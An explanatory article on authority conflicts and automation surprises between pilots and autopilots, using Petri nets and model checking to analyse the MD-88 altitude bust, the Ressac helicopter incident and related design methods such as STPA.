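# Authority conflicts between human operators and automated systems in aviation and human-robot teams

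## What an authority conflict is and how a Petri net represents one

An authority conflict occurs when a person and an automated system that can both control the same thing act on it in incompatible ways. For example, a pilot and an autopilot can both control an aircraft's vertical path, meaning whether it climbs, descends or stays level. This usually works well, because the autopilot does the routine flying and the pilot can step in. A conflict arises when, for instance, the autopilot is making the aircraft climb while the pilot is trying to keep it level. Such conflicts have contributed to airline accidents, and researchers have reproduced them in flight simulators and with remotely driven ground robots.

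Authority here means an agent's right to control a resource, and it is always relative to another agent that could control the same resource. In this field, a resource is anything an agent must have to reach a goal, such as the steering, the energy in a battery, or a piece of information.

### Autopilots, modes and automation surprises

An autopilot follows commands from a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and altitude with the desired ones and generates pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003, *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*). The desired values depend on the mode, a setting that determines what the automation tries to achieve. For example, the aircraft climbs or descends at a constant rate in vertical speed mode and keeps its current altitude in altitude hold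 mode.

Pilots select modes with switches on a panel, and a display shows which modes are active. They can also arm some modes, which then become active only when some condition holds. For example, a crew climbing to 6,000 feet can arm a mode that levels the aircraft off at that altitude. Shortly before the aircraft reaches 6,000 feet, the active mode changes without further action by the crew.

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?* (2012), count the autopilot as an agent alongside the pilot because it makes some mode changes without the pilot's prior consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot is doing.

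An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect. Often the pilot has lost track of the system's mode and gives a command that would be right in a different mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that this kind of error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response to the same input depends on its mode.

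Surprises of this sort are common. Joshi and colleagues cite a survey of 1,268 pilots, published by the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in 1999, in which 73% of respondents said they had inadvertently selected a wrong mode and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. They also cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found 184 incidents with mode awareness problems in NASA's database of voluntary safety reports. These figures are old and don't show how often this happens per flight, but they suggest that the problem goes well beyond a few careless crews.

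### Three classes of conflict

Pizziol and colleagues define two agents as being in conflict when one agent's action tends to take the system to a state Sa, the other's action tends to take it to a state Sb, and Sa ≠ Sb. Neither agent has to have made a mistake. Each action may fit its agent's own plan, and the incoherence appears only at the level of the whole system. They call this a conflict only if the incoherence matters for safety or for the success of the mission.

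They distinguish three classes, and altitude serves to illustrate each of them.

- In a logical conflict the goals contradict each other. The aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent's goal is to climb to 6,000 feet while the other's is to descend to 2,000.
- In a physical conflict the goals are independent, but they draw on a resource that cannot serve both. One agent is responsible for the climb and another for a turn, and the engines do not have enough thrust for the climb rate and the turn rate together.
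- In a knowledge conflict the agents share a goal but hold different information about the state of the system. Both are meant to bring the aircraft to 5,000 feet. One works from an estimate of 6,000 feet and descends, and the other works from an estimate of 4,000 feet and climbs.

The classes need different remedies. A logical conflict requires a trade-off between the goals, and a physical conflict requires a way to share the resource. In a knowledge conflict, neither agent has to give anything up, because they would agree if they had the same altitude reading. But a logical conflict and a knowledge conflict can look identical, with one agent commanding a climb and the other a descent. A system that registers only the opposing commands cannot determine whether the pilot has a different goal, has misread the altimeter, or has read it correctly while the system's own sensor is wrong.

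Knowledge conflicts are the class that matters most for automation surprises, and they can turn into a struggle for control. Anyone supervising an automated system needs a mental model of both the aircraft and the automation. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* (2000), Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues trace erroneous commands to the moment when either model becomes inaccurate. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) give the same account of how an inaccurate mental model leads to an inappropriate control action in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*.

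Suppose an autopilot switches from level flight to a climb and the pilot doesn't notice. The pilot sees the altitude rising, mistakes this for a disturbance or a fault, and pushes the nose down. If the autopilot stays engaged, it counters the push to maintain the climb. The pilot and the autopilot are now working against each other on the same controls because the pilot missed one mode change.

An authority conflict may make the pilot less able to find out what is wrong. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes a vicious circle. An unexpected change in the plan leaves the operator with a wrong idea of the situation, which leads to an authority conflict. The conflict absorbs most of the operator's attention, so alarms and displays go unnoticed and the operator's idea of the situation gets worse. Psychologists call this narrowing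 of attention attentional tunnelling. It goes with perseveration, which means continuing to pursue a goal after the situation has made it wrong to do so. According to Tessier and Dehais, the French air accident investigation bureau linked attentional tunnelling to more than 40% of casualties in light aircraft crashes. That figure covers tunnelling from any cause, so it does not measure how often automation leads to it.

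### Access, preemption and control guarantee

Whether a disagreement becomes a struggle also depends on what each agent has the right to do. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, defined these rights for an authority controller they built into a ground robot, but the definitions apply equally well to a cockpit. They describe the authority of an agent X over a resource R, relative to another agent Y, by three rights.

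Access is X's right to use R to reach a goal. Preemption is X's right to use R as soon as X needs it, even if X must take it from Y. A control guarantee means that Y cannot take R back once X controls it.

Authority is relative, so X may be able to preempt Y but not a third agent Z. Each pair of agents that might control a resource has its own authority relationship over it. Within a pair, one agent gains authority at the other's expense, so if X obtains the control guarantee, Y can no longer preempt X.

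Mercier and colleagues list the combinations that can arise between two agents. The table leaves out those that only swap X and Y.

| Rights of X | Rights of Y | What happens when both need R |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Preemption | Only Y can use R |
| Access | Preemption | Y can take R from X at any time, and X must wait for Y |
| Preemption | Preemption | Each can take R from the other at any time |
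| Access | Access | Whoever holds R keeps it until they release it |

Mutual preemption can continue indefinitely. Suppose the pilot takes the flight path from the autopilot. The autopilot has lost the resource but still has the right to preempt, so it can take the flight path back, and the pilot can then do the same. The exchange ends only if one of them stops preempting or something changes their rights. Mercier and colleagues call this a competition and judge it inefficient or even dangerous.

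Two agents that have only access to a resource cannot have an authority conflict over it, because neither can take it while the other is using it. Mercier and colleagues call this arrangement cooperation. Its drawback is that if the agent in control is working from wrong information, the other has to wait even if it can see the mistake.

In every row of the table, an agent has a control guarantee exactly when the other agent lacks preemption. Two agents with access alone therefore each have a control guarantee, so the rights do not form a strict order of strength, although the paper presents them as growing stronger from access to preemption to control guarantee. A designer also cannot guarantee that the pilot keeps control of a resource while giving the automation the right to take it over at the same moment.

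In modern airliners, the pilot and the automation are close to mutual preemption. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) describes flight guidance as a shared resource that the crew and the autopilot may take over from each other, each using different sensors and logic. Mercier and colleagues also mention the opposite failure, in which the autopilot disconnects itself, the crew does not notice, and no one has authority for a while.

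### Three design faults that recur

In their 2014 paper, Pizziol and colleagues sort the poor automation designs described in accident analyses into three kinds: automatic mode changes, operator actions that have no effect, and operator actions that have side effects. The classification draws on earlier work by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and others. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Leveson, give a longer list that adds ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour and lack of appropriate feedback.

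An automatic, or indirect, mode change is one that the automation makes without a command from the pilot at that moment. Rodriguez and colleagues give an example from a fictional flight management system modeled on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner. The aircraft is descending along a computed path. If it is above a speed limit when it is 750 feet higher than the altitude at which that limit applies, the system levels the aircraft off. The descent resumes when the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit. One display shows a message about the speed limit, but the display of current modes stays the same throughout, so the pilot has no way to know that the system has switched modes.

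An operator's action can have no effect either because the system limits the operator's authority to keep the aircraft out of a hazardous state, or because the command is meaningless in the current mode. Joshi and colleagues warn that a limit may block a manoeuvre that an extreme situation requires, and that a pilot who gets no sign that the system has rejected a command may carry on as if it had gone through.

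A side effect occurs when an action also changes something else, for instance when a pilot adjusts the heading and the vertical mode changes too. Joshi and colleagues found one in a representative specification of a flight guidance system. The switch for the flight director, which shows steering cues on the pilot's display, also affects whether the display shows the current modes. Pressing the switch while the modes are displayed may or may not remove them, depending on four conditions. One is whether the copilot's flight director is on, which the pilot can check only by looking at the copilot's display. Even the engineers who wrote the specification found such effects hard to predict without formal analysis.

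These features are useful, so designers cannot simply remove them. Automatic mode changes come with delegating work to a machine, and Joshi and colleagues argue that eliminating them would mean losing the benefits of automation. Many side effects are convenient shortcuts. The features become dangerous mainly when feedback is poor. Pizziol and colleagues distinguish two cases. A transition from one mode to another is hidden if the automation gives no signal of it, and unseen if the automation gives a signal but the pilot misses it. In both cases the pilot does not know that the mode has changed, but a hidden transition is a defect in the structure of the system, while a signal that someone might miss is only a potential weakness.

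### Petri nets from the beginning

Such transitions are hard to find by reading a specification, but Petri nets can help. A Petri net is a graph that represents the changing state of a system. Murata's widely used tutorial, *Petri Nets* (1989), traces the idea to Carl Adam Petri's 1962 dissertation.

The graph has two kinds of node. Places, drawn as circles, stand for conditions, such as "the autopilot is in climb mode". Transitions, drawn as bars or boxes, stand for events, such as "the pilot presses the altitude hold button". Each arrow runs from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. A token is a dot in a place, and in the simplest reading it means that the condition holds. The distribution of tokens over all the places is called the marking, and it represents the state of the whole system.

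Pizziol and colleagues write a Petri net as a tuple (P, T, F, B). P is a finite set of places and T a finite set of transitions. F and B describe the arrows, and each assigns a whole number to every pair of a place and a transition. F(p, t) is the number of tokens that transition t takes out of place p, and B(p, t) is the number that t puts into p. A zero means that there is no arrow. (Other authors, Murata among them, use the letter F for the set of arrows itself.)

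One rule governs how the net behaves. Write M(p) for the number of tokens in place p. A transition t is enabled, meaning able to fire, if every place holds at least as many tokens as t takes from it:

M(p) ≥ F(p, t) for every place p.

When t fires, the new marking M′ is

M′(p) = M(p) − F(p, t) + B(p, t).

Murata illustrates the rule with the chemical reaction 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O. The reaction is a transition that takes two tokens from the hydrogen place and one from the oxygen place, and puts two into the water place. If the net starts with two hydrogen tokens and two oxygen tokens, the transition can fire once, leaving one oxygen token and two water tokens. It cannot fire again without more hydrogen, however much oxygen is left.

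An enabled transition does not have to fire. In the nets that Pizziol and colleagues use, each transition has an attached event, such as pressing a button or reaching a certain speed, and fires only when it is enabled and the event occurs.

### Two tokens and a hidden transition

The basic model of an authority conflict needs only four places. An autopilot can be in state S1 or state S2, such as level flight or climb. One token marks the autopilot's actual state. A second token marks the state the pilot has reason to think the autopilot is in, based on the pilot's own actions and the signals the pilot has perceived. Both tokens start in S1.

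The net has two transitions. The shared transition, T2, represents a change that both parties know about, for example because the pilot commanded it. It moves both the autopilot's token and the pilot's token from S1 to S2. The hidden transition, T1, represents a change that the autopilot makes without any signal. It moves only the autopilot's token from S1 to S2.

| Place | Start | If T2 fires | If T1 fires instead |
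|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in S1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Autopilot in S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pilot's awareness in S1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pilot's awareness in S2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After T1 has fired, the aircraft is climbing but the pilot thinks it is level. T2 needs a token in both S1 places, and the autopilot's S1 place no longer has one. Nothing in the net can put it back, so T2 is now dead, meaning it cannot fire from the current state or any later one. Zouari's *A Structure Causality Relation for Liveness Characterisation* formally defines a transition as dead from a marking if no marking reachable from there enables it.

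T2 can no longer fire, even though the button in the cockpit may still work, because T2 represents a change that starts with both parties in S1 and they can no longer start from there.

The mismatch, with one token in S2 and the other in S1, is visible only to someone who knows what the places mean. Mathematically, they are four separate places, and no rule forbids this combination of tokens. Pizziol and colleagues point out that finding conflicts by meaning would require a list of every possible inconsistency, which is hardly feasible. Software can instead search for a dead transition, which requires no information about what the places represent.

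The four-place net is slightly too small to show this properly, because T2 is also dead after it fires normally, when both tokens are in S2 and cannot return. Adding a second shared transition that moves both tokens from S2 back to S1 fixes this. The pilot and the autopilot can then alternate between S1 and S2 indefinitely, as long as they move together. If T1 fires once, the autopilot's token is in S2 while the pilot's is in S1. Neither shared transition then has the tokens it needs, so both are dead.

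The same model can represent the other design faults with small changes. To represent an operator action that has no effect, T2 fires first and moves both tokens to S2, then a hidden transition returns the autopilot's token to S1. The automation has undone the pilot's action without the pilot knowing. To represent a side effect, the net has a pair of tokens for each of two settings. The pilot's action moves both tokens for the first setting, as intended, but moves only the autopilot's token for the second. In both cases, a shared transition is dead afterwards.

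Pizziol and colleagues (2012) call this situation a "deadlock", by which they mean a net in which at least one transition cannot fire. The standard meaning is narrower. Esparza's lecture notes *Petri Nets* (2015) define a net as deadlock-free if every marking it can reach enables at least one transition, so a deadlock is a state in which no transition can fire. The small net above meets both definitions, because nothing can fire after T1. In a more realistic net that also has places and transitions for the heading, the pilot can keep changing the heading while T2 is dead. That is a deadlock by the 2012 paper's definition but not by the standard one, so "dead transition" is the safer term.

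Checking only for dead transitions can also miss a problem. In the made-up descent system of Rodriguez and colleagues, the automation levels the aircraft off and later resumes the descent by itself. In a Petri net of that system, the autopilot's token would leave S1 and eventually return, enabling the shared transition again. By definition the transition would never be dead, yet the pilot would have the wrong mode in mind for a time. When Pizziol and colleagues tried their method on an autopilot they had designed, they looked for the patterns of hidden transitions as well as for dead transitions, but they still do not guarantee that the method finds every conflict.

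## Two surprises traced in models: an MD-88 airliner and the Ressac unmanned helicopter

Researchers have rebuilt two real automation surprises as formal models, partly to find out whether software could have predicted them. One happened to an airline crew in a simulator of the MD-88, a twin-engine airliner, and the other during a test flight of Ressac, an unmanned helicopter owned by the French aerospace research centre Onera.

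### An MD-88 climbs through its altitude

The NASA researcher Everett Palmer reported the MD-88 case in 1995. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew simulated missions of about two hours each, some in a DC-9 and some in an MD-88. The case was one of five in which a crew strayed from its altitude. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells it almost second by second.

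Four pitch modes matter here: vertical speed mode, airspeed mode, altitude hold and level-off mode. In airspeed mode, the aircraft climbs at whatever rate keeps its airspeed constant. Neither airspeed mode nor vertical speed mode levels the aircraft off at a particular altitude, so to end a climb at a chosen altitude, the pilot arms a separate setting called altitude capture. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot enters level-off mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly and then switches to altitude hold. The autopilot's own name for this mode is also altitude capture, so "level-off mode" is clearer.

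The trap is that the autopilot disarms the capture as soon as it enters level-off mode.

The crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed the capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the airspeed button, which left the capture armed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered level-off mode by itself and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. With the capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off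 at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed again. Until the autopilot entered level-off mode, switching between vertical speed and airspeed only changed how the aircraft would reach 5,000 feet. A moment later, the same kind of action cancelled the 5,000-foot limit. The display showed the transition by removing ALT from one window and adding ALT CAP in another. This went unseen, but nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second.

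Other pilots might have been just as puzzled. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 89 airline pilots to explain a related event, in which a pilot selects a new altitude just as the capture begins and the aircraft keeps climbing instead of levelling off. About 49% gave only sound explanations and 42% gave none. Across all events in the questionnaire, pilots with more flight experience did no better.

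### Comparing the autopilot with a pilot's idea of it

Rushby's method starts with two state machines, each of which lists the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. One machine describes the autopilot, and the other describes what a pilot might plausibly believe about it. A program then runs both on the same events, in every possible order, and checks at each state whether they still agree. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking. Rushby used the Murphi tool from Stanford University.

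The pilot's machine has a single yes-or-no variable that records whether the pilot thinks the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. Pressing the capture button turns it on, and pressing the button again or reaching the altitude turns it off. The machine has no level-off mode, but this need not be a fault, because a useful mental model leaves out details the pilot can do without.

The autopilot's machine has two variables: the pitch mode, and whether the capture is armed. The autopilot will stop the climb if the capture is armed or if level-off mode is already active. The two machines therefore agree as long as this condition holds:

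pilot expects a capture = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is level-off).

Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer. The sequence that led to it matches the one from the simulator, but without the intermediate switch to airspeed mode.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a capture? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
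| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The same comparison can also be done on paper for a system this small. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) drew both machines and merged the two autopilot states that lead to levelling off, because the pilot's model does not distinguish them. In the merged diagram, an arrow missing from the pilot's diagram shows that selecting vertical speed or airspeed can take the autopilot out of the capture. Palmer also built his own Murphi model of the pilot, the autopilot and the aircraft. In *Murphi busts an altitude*, Palmer (1999) reports that this model failed on the sequence that the simulator had recorded.

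Finding this fault again proves little because everyone involved already knew about it, but the attempts to repair it are more informative. In *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, Leveson and Palmer (1997) modelled the software and searched the model for features that tend to cause operator mistakes. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot reaches altitude hold. When Rushby put this change into his model, Murphi found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed altitude hold partway through the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, while the pilot still expected it to work later. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem in their manual analysis, though they had warned that their repair might interfere with other desired behaviour.

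Rushby then let altitude hold suspend the capture instead of disarming it, so that the capture would resume when the pilot selected a climb mode again. Murphi found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during level-off would expect this to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby therefore made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. Murphi then explored all seven reachable states and found no mismatches.

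This last repair is questionable because an operator action with no effect, here a button press, is one of the recurring design faults that Pizziol and colleagues list. Murphi reported no error because Rushby's change also stops the press from affecting the pilot's variable. The model therefore assumes the pilot knows that the press had no effect, but a real pilot might not. Rushby notes that the best solution is not obvious and that he chose this one for simplicity.

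Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at arbitrary moments. Without help, this pilot's belief soon fails to match the autopilot's state. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each of the pilot's own actions. This shows that the light provides enough information, but not that a busy pilot would look at it every time.

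### Are the mental models guesswork?

Rushby's method needs a description of the mode logic, a pilot's mental model, and a statement of how the two correspond. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, explain that a mental model is hard to extract from an individual because it changes as the person learns and forgets, and because what someone knows in general differs from the part they use during a task. They still think imperfect models are worth using, since a problem that appears with one model has some chance of recurring with other people.

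Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, argues that the analyst does not need any real pilot's mental model. In his view, most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. If the autopilot's behaviour depends on a change that the interface doesn't show, every model a pilot could build from the interface will sometimes be wrong. A generic model based on the manual, the switches and the displays is enough to expose such a design. Rushby reports that he and his colleagues also applied the approach to the autopilots of the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737 and found exactly the scenarios behind known surprises.

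He also proposes a way to make the models less arbitrary. Work by Denis Javaux suggests that pilots simplify what they learned in training as they gain experience, forgetting rare transitions and merging similar rules. A program could apply both simplifications to a model taken from the training manual, and designers could then check their automation against the simplified model as well.

This is a good answer for faults that the design itself causes. The evidence is weaker than three aircraft might suggest, because the analysts knew about each surprise beforehand. The cases therefore don't show how many unknown faults the method would find, or how many false alarms it would raise. The extra mismatches in the repaired MD-88 logic are better evidence, since the earlier manual analysis had not reported them. The survey by Mauro and colleagues adds some independent support. In it, 42% of pilots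 could not explain a related surprise, so a model of a pilot who doesn't understand captures is plausible, although the other answers show that no single model fits everyone.

The method can miss problems for other reasons. Rushby points out that it does not cover pilots who are overloaded or who fail to recall the right mental model, and he does not know how closely his description matches the real MD-88 autopilot. Bredereke and Lankenau also report Hourizi and Johnson's criticism that losing track of the mode is only part of the problem. People tend to look for signs that confirm the mode they have in mind, and a model with one variable for the pilot's belief does not represent this.

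### The same climb as a Petri net

In 2012, Pizziol and colleagues modelled the MD-88 case as a Petri net containing only what the pilot and the autopilot do, without any mental model. The net has places for whether the capture is armed and for each relevant pitch mode, and its transitions belong to either the pilot or the autopilot.

At the target altitude, the net can move to altitude hold only if there is a token in "capture armed" or "level-off mode". The autopilot removes the "capture armed" token when it enters level-off mode, and the pilot removes the "level-off mode" token by selecting vertical speed. When the aircraft then reaches 5,000 feet, the transition to altitude hold cannot fire, so the event is lost and the climb continues. Pizziol and colleagues describe the autopilot's side of the net as blocked, and they call the case a knowledge conflict because neither agent properly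 assessed the consequences of its actions or explained them to the other.

This approach requires a list of what each agent can do, but no theory of what the pilot believes. The result depends on which actions the modeller includes, and Pizziol and colleagues left out those they considered irrelevant. In the simulator, the captain pressed the altitude hold button and the aircraft levelled off, so the real autopilot was not stuck. If the net included that button and a way to arm the capture again, the transition to altitude hold could fire at some later altitude. The transition would then not be dead, so a search for dead transitions alone would miss the surprise.

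### Ressac resumes on a different leg

The Ressac surprise happened by chance in July 2011, during an experiment meant to test the helicopter's planning software. The plan had three legs, from the starting position to waypoint alpha, then to beta, then to gamma. One pilot sat at the ground control station and another stood in the field. Regulations also required a safety pilot, who could flip a switch to cut off the automation and take over at any time, for as long as he wanted. About a dozen other team members were following the mission or doing other tasks.

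Normally the software moves to the second leg when the helicopter reaches alpha. It then sends a message to the ground station, where the display and the operators' procedure move to the second leg too.

While Ressac was flying towards alpha, it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land the helicopter. On the way he accidentally flew over alpha. The software registered the waypoint, moved to the second leg and sent its message. The message had no effect on the operators' side, because the procedure could advance only under automatic piloting. When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed control back to the automation, and Ressac headed for beta.

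| Event | Who is flying | Leg in the software | Leg in the operators' procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission starts | Automation | To alpha | To alpha |
| Rain begins | Safety pilot | To alpha | To alpha |
| Helicopter crosses alpha by accident | Safety pilot | To beta | To alpha |
| Rain stops | Automation | To beta | To alpha |

The operators expected the helicopter to continue towards alpha. They took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic, and nobody on the test team worked out what it was doing.

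The safety pilot had both preemption and a control guarantee, so nobody fought over the controls. The problem was missing information about the transfer. The software could not detect the position of the safety pilot's switch, so it still registered automatic piloting throughout the manual flight. Legs were supposed to change only under automatic piloting, and the software applied that rule correctly given the information it had.

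### Why the search is for dead transitions

A person looking at the net can see at once that the software is on the second leg and the operators are on the first. Pizziol and colleagues note another mismatch, in which the software's place for normal piloting has a token and the operators' corresponding place has none. As in the four-place net, neither mismatch breaks a rule.

Software could detect them only if it had a list of the combinations that count as wrong. Rushby's condition for the MD-88 is in effect one entry in such a list, and it works because he already knew which two things to compare. A difference between the agents also doesn't always indicate a problem. For instance, the piloting mismatch would arise whenever the safety pilot took over, even if the helicopter crossed no waypoint.

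The dead transition on the operators' side is a clearer sign. The software sends its message only when it moves from the first leg to the second. It has already made that move, and the plan never returns to the first leg, so the software will not send the message again and the operators' place for the second leg can never receive a token.

Even so, the human half of the Ressac net partly serves as a mental model. It represents the procedure and the ground station display, which amounts to assuming that the operators expect whatever these indicate. That assumption was reasonable on this flight, but it would have been less reasonable if an operator had been watching the helicopter and noticed it cross alpha.

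### Sharing the decision or informing the other agent

Pizziol and colleagues propose two ways to fix a hidden transition. The designer can remove it, so that the agents change state only through a shared decision, or keep it and inform the other agent whenever it fires.

On Ressac, sharing the decision could mean that the software waits for an operator's agreement before starting a new leg. This would have prevented the surprise, but operators would have to approve every waypoint, which defeats part of the purpose of an autonomous helicopter. Informing the other agent could mean updating the ground station's display during manual flight as well, which is less intrusive. The software could also receive a signal from the safety pilot's switch.

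Informing a person is less reliable than informing a machine, because a person can miss or misread the message. Pizziol and colleagues represent this with a "pseudo-firing", which marks the human's state in the net as uncertain instead of moving the token as if the message had certainly arrived. In the MD-88 case, for example, the autopilot displayed the mode change, but far too late for the captain to take it into account.

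Earlier information might have helped more. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show both the current mode and the conditions that will make the system switch to another. An MD-88 display built this way would have warned the captain that the capture was about to disarm while he could still avoid turning the vertical speed wheel.

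### Finding conflicts at design time

Both analyses started from a surprise that had already happened. Designers need methods that find conflicts before anyone flies the system, including conflicts that arise when the operator fully understands the automation.

Frédéric Vanderhaegen's dissonance analysis searches for dissonances, his term for conflicts between pieces of knowledge. In *Dissonance Engineering* (2014), he writes the knowledge of drivers and of a car's speed control system as rules, each with a condition and an action. A program selects the rules that apply in a situation and looks for pairs with opposite actions.

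One of his examples is aquaplaning, when water on the road makes the tyres lose their grip. The driver should neither brake nor accelerate. But the water slows the car below its set speed, so the speed control accelerates. The driver may then brake to switch the system off, which is also wrong. Ten drivers who used such systems all agreed that these contradictions were real.

The program also generates possible misuses by swapping actions between related rules. One such misuse was a driver using the set-speed buttons instead of the pedals. Eight of the ten drivers saw no problem with this. The other two considered it dangerous, because a driver who no longer needs the pedals may sit with crossed legs and be slow to brake in an emergency.

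A later version, *Toward a Petri Net Based Approach to Support Risk Analysis of Dissonances*, represents the rules as Petri nets and separates contradictions within one agent's knowledge from interferences between the instructions of different agents. Vanderhaegen (2021), in *Heuristic-based method for conflict discovery of shared control*, extended the search to lane keeping and cruise control, and checked the resulting conflicts with 43 drivers and with 17 participants in a tutorial. Their judgements help to rule out implausible conflicts, but they do not measure how often the conflicts occur on the road. The rule-based search also works only if someone has written down the relevant rules, so it would miss the MD-88 surprise if the list omitted the disarming of the capture.

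System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers a wider range of causes. As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, it is based on the premise that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Both the MD-88 and Ressac cases fit that description. Analysts map who controls what and which feedback each controller receives, then ask when giving or withholding a command would be dangerous.

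Teams make this harder because their members can change roles and pass authority to one another during a task. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, supervised by Leveson, extends the analysis to such teams. It examines combinations of commands from several controllers and checks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. An algorithm keeps the number of combinations manageable. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the method found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system missed. The method is designed to examine transfers like the Ressac takeover, in which one controller did not know that authority had changed hands.

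Simonsen and Berby, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describe a related extension for missions with several drones. Observers of these missions had found unclear roles, poor communication and mismatched intentions between the operators and the autonomous drones. STPA can account for such problems even when nobody can express them as mode logic, but it relies on the analysts' judgement and, unlike a model checker, does not search every state.

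Some recent formal work considers people who do not respond as the designer expects. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system that alerts the pilot to an unreliable sensor and learns from the pilot's feedback. The model specifies what the automation and the pilot each guarantee to do, and software checks whether the requirements on their interaction follow from these guarantees. The analysis then drops the assumption that the pilot always answers an alert, to test whether the system can handle unanswered alerts. This goes a step further than Rushby's model, in which the pilot could forget but always looked at the light.

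*Using Petri Nets for Context-Adaptive Robot Explanations* (2025) makes a similar allowance for a robot that explains its errors. In its Petri net, once the robot has informed the user, the user can either act or ignore the explanation. The analysis verifies that the user always gets a chance to fix the error before the robot shuts down. However, the net treats the user as informed once the robot has given the explanation, so it leaves out the case where the message doesn't get through.

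*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) tests the machine more thoroughly. The controller regulates altitude, vertical speed and airspeed during cruise and step climbs. The analysis adds sensor noise and sensor failures, generates test scenarios from a formal model, and verifies which situations the simulations covered. The ROSACE benchmark represents autonomous flight, so this kind of analysis would need a model of the pilot's actions to find a surprise like the one on the MD-88.

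Language models offer a different way to look for mismatches in meaning. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) presents a system that searches open-source drone autopilots for logic flaws, which often can't be identified by any single test. One AI agent reads the code and proposes a possible flaw, another writes and runs a simulator test for it, and a third examines the flight logs to determine whether the flaw is real. Nobody has to list every inconsistency in advance, the obstacle that led Pizziol and colleagues to search for dead transitions. But the system tests only the flaws that its first agent proposes, so unlike an exhaustive search of a model, it cannot show that no flaws remain.

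## Predicting conflicts in an experimental autopilot and testing them on pilots

The MD-88 and Ressac models reconstruct surprises that had already happened. In their 2014 paper, Pizziol and colleagues instead tried to predict conflicts in an autopilot they had designed. They searched a Petri net model of it for transitions that could cause a conflict, then tested how ten pilots in a flight simulator coped when those transitions fired.

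### The three patterns as Petri nets

The search uses the basic two-token net and its two variants as patterns, one for each of the three recurring design faults. In each pattern, a shared transition is dead.

| Pattern | What fires | Autopilot's state afterwards | Pilot's awareness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated behaviour | A hidden change from S1 to S2 | S2 | S1 |
| Operator authority limits | A shared change from S1 to S2, then a hidden change back to S1 | S1 | S2 |
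| Side effect | A shared change of setting A from S1 to S2, which also moves setting B from S3 to S4, but only for the autopilot | A in S2, B in S4 | A in S2, B in S3 |

The model assumes that a pilot who perceives a signal also understands it, so the patterns represent missed signals but not misread ones.

Automated behaviour includes changes that the pilot armed earlier and changes that need no pilot input. *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification* gives airspeed protection as an example of the second kind. Peysakhovich (2016) recounts a fatal example in *Study of pupil diameter and eye movements to enhance flight safety*, the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 near Amsterdam in February 2009. A faulty altimeter sent a reading of −8 feet to the system that controls engine thrust, and the system changed mode. The crew were busy with the approach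 and didn't notice. The aircraft stalled, and nine people died.

*The Neuroergonomics of Aircraft Cockpits*, a position paper on eye tracking (Peysakhovich, Lefrançois and colleagues, 2018), describes how a side effect of switching computers contributed to an incident on a Flybe Dash 8 approaching Exeter in September 2010. The captain had lost part of his main flight display and switched to another air data computer to restore it. This did not restore the display, but it disengaged the two modes controlling the aircraft's altitude and vertical speed. Neither pilot noticed until a terrain warning sounded, when the aircraft was more than 700 feet below the selected altitude.

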